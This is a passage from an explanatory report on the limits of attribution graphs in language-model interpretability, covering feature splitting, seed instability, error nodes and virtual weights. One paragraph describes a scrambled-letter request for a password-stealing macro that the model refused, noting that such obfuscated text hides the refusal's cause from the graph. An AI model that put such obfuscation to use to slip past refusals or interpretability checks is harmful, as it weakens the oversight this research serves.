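An attribution graph's resolution is how finely its features separate one computational role from another, which depends partly on how many features researchers choose to train. It has no fixed scale, unlike a brain scanner's resolution, which is a length, such as the 1.5 mm voxel width described above. Training more features gives finer distinctions, but not always the ones a researcher needs.

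### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary of features on the same model, a broad feature from the smaller dictionary often breaks up into several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is narrow in this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that it responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part has little to do with naming Austin, but it might be what matters on a prompt about a Texas court.

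*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting on a task with known answers, identifying a token's first letter. The researchers trained simple classifiers on features from the Gemma Scope autoencoders and limited each classifier to a fixed number of features. If a single feature represents "starts with L", adding a second should barely help. Going from one feature to two clearly improved the classifier for L, so the autoencoder had split that concept, but it made almost no difference for N. Splitting was more common in autoencoders with fewer active features per token.

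Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both should be active. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for tokens that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but training penalises every active feature. If the decoder vector of the "lion" feature includes the "starts with L" direction, the dictionary can produce the same output without the general feature, which then stays off on "lion".

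When a specific feature absorbs some of a general feature's cases, the general feature's label doesn't show the gap. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. In an acronym graph like the one for "DAG", a researcher might find no "starts with L" feature on the word "Lion" and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the letter. Adding features doesn't solve the problem, because *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones.

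Because of feature splitting, no "say during" feature was active on all twelve of the prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Ameisen and colleagues add that the features became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but would leave more of the model's computation in the error nodes, so no single size avoids both problems.

Grouping features into supernodes by hand fixes some of this, but it is laborious and probably loses some information. Ameisen and colleagues expect the solution to be a dictionary with several levels of generality. One candidate is the "Matryoshka" autoencoder, named after nested Russian dolls. Its training requires a small set of features to reconstruct the model's activations on its own, which encourages that set to stay general while the remaining features add detail.

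### Different seeds, different features

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If features were units of the language model, as neurons are, two runs with different seeds should find mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

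Features come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

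By this standard, two dictionaries for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The proportion was still falling slowly as they added seeds, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

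Two other tests used dictionaries of very different sizes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of only 15 features and retrained it five times on ORZ-7B, an open reasoning model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with up to a million features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Language model | Type of dictionary | Number of features | Share that recurred with another seed |
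|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | Autoencoder | 15 | 93% |
| Pythia-160M | Autoencoder | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Autoencoder | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder | about 1 million | about 2% |

The rows differ in more than dictionary size, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from size alone. But when Paulo and Belrose varied only dictionary size on Pythia, larger dictionaries again shared a smaller proportion of their features.

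The Gemma result is the most relevant to attribution graphs because it concerns transcoders. Only about 22,000 features in the million-feature dictionary, or 2%, were stable. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, and in most of the configurations tested, more than half of the stable features corresponded to single neurons. The 2% figure overstates the instability in graphs, because features that match neurons are active disproportionately often. Still, enlarging the dictionary added few stable features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski see little reason to expect that further growth would help.

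The overlap also depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased it, and that dictionaries trained with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations agreed more than those trained with TopK. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders use JumpReLU, which should make them more stable, but they have 10 to 30 million features, which probably makes them less stable. None of these studies measured the net effect directly.

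Users of public dictionaries may not notice that the features depend on the random seed used in training. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection. Other researchers had reported that features from neighbouring layers of the collection match well, and some of this agreement may come from the shared seed.

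### Whether a feature is a unit of the model

A feature with a clear label may not reappear when a dictionary is trained again with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then test the description on new text. Features that recurred scored higher on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. In one dictionary, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words.

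Stability provides information that readability scores do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared autoencoders for GPT-2 with autoencoders for a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The dictionaries for the trained model had a large set of stable features, while those for the random model had almost none. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a plausible description is.

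Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features a model really uses. Two dictionaries might divide the same information about Texas differently, one into features for law and geography and the other into features for cities and politics. On the Dallas prompt, the active features in each could still add up to nearly the same vector.

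This makes the Texas group a better candidate for a unit of the model than any single feature inside it. The objection doesn't undermine the experiment that replaced Texas with California, because that experiment tested how Haiku responded to the combined effect of a group. Claims about one feature, or about the number of features in a circuit, are more vulnerable to it. A researcher could check them by training a second transcoder with a new seed, tracing the same prompt, and seeing whether the same groups and connections reappear.

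### What the errors hide

Even with stable features, part of each computation ends up in the error nodes. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published two graphs of their 18-layer model on a phrase from the US patent office, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Each used a dictionary of 10 million features. The last column follows from the relation between the two scores given earlier:

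| Graph | Completeness | Replacement | Average steps back to an input or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | about 2.0 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | about 2.9 |

At a typical step, each graph leaves about a fifth of the input unexplained. Over whole paths, errors are the source of 39% of the influence on "telephone" in the cross-layer graph and 63% in the per-layer graph, where the paths are longer.

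These scores come from one short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged scores over a set of ordinary passages, and there they got their largest improvement by switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders, though some of it may come from the cross-layer transcoders skipping steps that the original model takes. Adding features gave large but diminishing gains.

On some prompts, error nodes obscure most of the computation. The researchers sent a chat model a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for an office macro that would find and steal passwords. The model refused, and features for refusal were active where its reply began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

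Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the text is so unlike the transcoder's training data. It is still a serious weakness for anyone using graphs to study attacks on a model, since attackers often write strange text on purpose. A larger transcoder might help with rare concepts that have no feature yet, but it would help less with kinds of text that are missing from the training data.

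### Features that stay off

Error nodes mark where the explanation is missing, but suppressed features do not appear in the graph at all, because their activation is zero and inactive features have no nodes.

The graph does show active features that push an output down. Lindsey and colleagues found one in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely specifically when "Austin" is the probable next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

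An attribution graph omits inactive features, even when their suppression helps explain the output. When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, Haiku answers partly because recognising Jordan suppresses "can't answer" features that are active by default in a conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of these features receives +3 from features for the conversation format and −4 from "known answer" features. The total is −1, so the feature stays off. A graph of the answer "Basketball" then has no "can't answer" node, and no edge to show that the model's familiarity with Jordan switched it off.

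Researchers can find such features by comparing two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked about both Jordan and the unknown Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of the prompts. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan, which makes them worth examining. Researchers can then add them to the Jordan graph and trace their inputs, because a feature still receives input when it is off. In the example, the trace would show both the +3 and the −4.

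An attribution graph lets researchers explore a computation without starting from a hypothesis. Comparing paired prompts gives up some of that freedom, because researchers need a good guess about which prompts to compare. If a model omits something for a reason they don't suspect, they won't know which second prompt would reveal the suppressed feature.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, in which researchers switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive features become active. For Haiku, a 20-token prompt would need around 4,700 runs. The search would also miss any feature that two active features each suppress, because switching off one would leave the other still suppressing it.

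### How many prompts the method can explain

The best-known estimate of coverage across prompts comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote in March 2025 that their graphs of Haiku gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

The figure is the researchers' judgement, which they say is difficult to quantify. They give no scoring rule and chose the prompts themselves, so it is not a success rate for everyday use of Haiku. It could well be lower on long conversations. It also predates the work on tracing attention patterns, which might raise it, since some failures came from not tracing attention. Even in the cases counted as satisfying, Lindsey and colleagues say that they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

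Long outputs are also hard to explain, because each graph covers the choice of only one token. It treats all the earlier text as fixed input, even text the model wrote itself. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the wrong answer because of a mistake at token 300. A graph of the answer might lead back to token 300, but explaining the mistake would take a second graph for that token.

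Tracing the whole text would take 1,000 graphs. Annotating them by hand, at one or two hours each, would take a person at least six months of full-time work. Automatic annotation would cost only $50 to $600 at the prices Patel and colleagues reported, but the automatic labels in their study often failed to explain how a model reached its answer.

The graphs become less complete as the text grows. Haiku averages 235 active features per token. At that rate, the circuit-tracer library's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes would be enough for every active feature in a text of about 32 tokens, but only about 3% of those in a text of 1,000 tokens.

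### Connections that hold for every prompt

Researchers could avoid tracing prompts one at a time if they could read the connections between features directly, as a programmer reads source code. Part of each edge in an attribution graph is the same on every prompt. For two features in a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},\,t} .$$

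The formula adds up what the source feature $s$ writes before the target feature $t$'s layer, and measures how well the sum matches the pattern that activates $t$. Multiplying this result by the source's activation gives the source's direct effect on the target at the same token. The formula leaves out effects that travel through attention, because attention patterns change from prompt to prompt.

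Many large virtual weights are accidental connections, which researchers call interference. Features all read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their vectors inevitably overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, the stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, in magnitude. Among 2 million random unit vectors, the best match for any one of them would have a dot product of around 0.1 by chance.

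Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no obvious link to games. They also examined the connections of 1,000 features using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined two features that were never active together. These weights can't have raised the target feature's activation anywhere in that text, though they might do so in a larger sample.

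One correction is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. The version that the researchers prefer is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\, a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the source and target activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. If this weighted average is 5, a virtual weight of 0.3 becomes 1.5. If the two features are never active together, the weighted average is zero, so even a virtual weight of 2 becomes zero.

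For the game feature, this correction kept the connections to another game feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But it can also move a tiny virtual weight to the top of the list if the two features often occur together. It also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature always keeps another off, the two are never active together and their TWERA is zero, however important the connection is. The suppressed features that are missing from single graphs can therefore be missing here too.

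Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject works better. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on two-digit additions (2,931 in the 18-layer model) and could make sense of most of the connections. In Haiku, for instance, features for adding a 6 to a 9 and a 7 to an 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. Outside orderly areas like addition, they found the connections mostly hard to understand.

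### Interference in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, later looked for interference in a model small enough to examine almost completely. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features and an error term, then wrote out a separate weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including connections through attention. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's parameter count.

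They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's *helpfulness* is how much worse the model predicts text, on average, when the researchers remove it. Removing a harmful weight improves the predictions, so its helpfulness is negative. Helpfulness takes a great deal of data to measure, so they also used *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much a weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that connects a source to the logit of token $j$,

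$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[ s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j) \big],$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$.

The formula shows how a large weight can be unimportant. Suppose the source has an activation of 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

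One such case occurs in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to finish with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights. Ranking by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and both are plausible after "IN" in a word written in capitals.

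A weight's size can still be informative. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights towards pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

If interference were the only obstacle, removing it should leave a model that people can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

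| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, and 0.07 nats means about 7% less. The model can do without most of these weights, but even the smallest version in the table has 50 million for a one-layer model. Keeping only 1% of them brought the number close to the original model's 2.9 million parameters, but made the predictions much worse.

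A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Many helped only a little, so the researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights would supply 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate ignores how removing many at once might change their effects.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units. A model might look complicated when described token by token but much simpler when described in terms of languages or parts of speech. The choice of units also matters for global weights. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, which make hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, and researchers can't read the weights between them unless they find units for which nearly all the weights are negligible.

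### Which models have public graphs

The most capable model with a large public collection of graphs is still Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and traced in March 2025. Among the open models discussed above, the largest with transcoder graphs is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026). Ready-made transcoders are available for larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

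For larger open models, the limits are technical and financial. Anyone can download the weights and record the activations, but tracing features also requires training a transcoder. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions. A cross-layer transcoder for it with 10 million features would have about 3.4 trillion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the model. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features would have about 160 billion. Tracing the model's own neurons doesn't require training a transcoder.

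Outsiders can't do any of this for closed models, whatever their budget, but the companies that own the models can, and at least one has. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods used experimentally in its alignment assessment. The method therefore isn't limited to small or old models, though most of the public evidence comes from them.

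It is unclear whether anyone has published a full graph of a 2026 frontier model that outsiders can explore. Publishing one would let them check the labels and follow the connections, as they can for Haiku. Testing the graph by changing activations would also require access to the model's internals, which Anthropic hasn't released even for Haiku.
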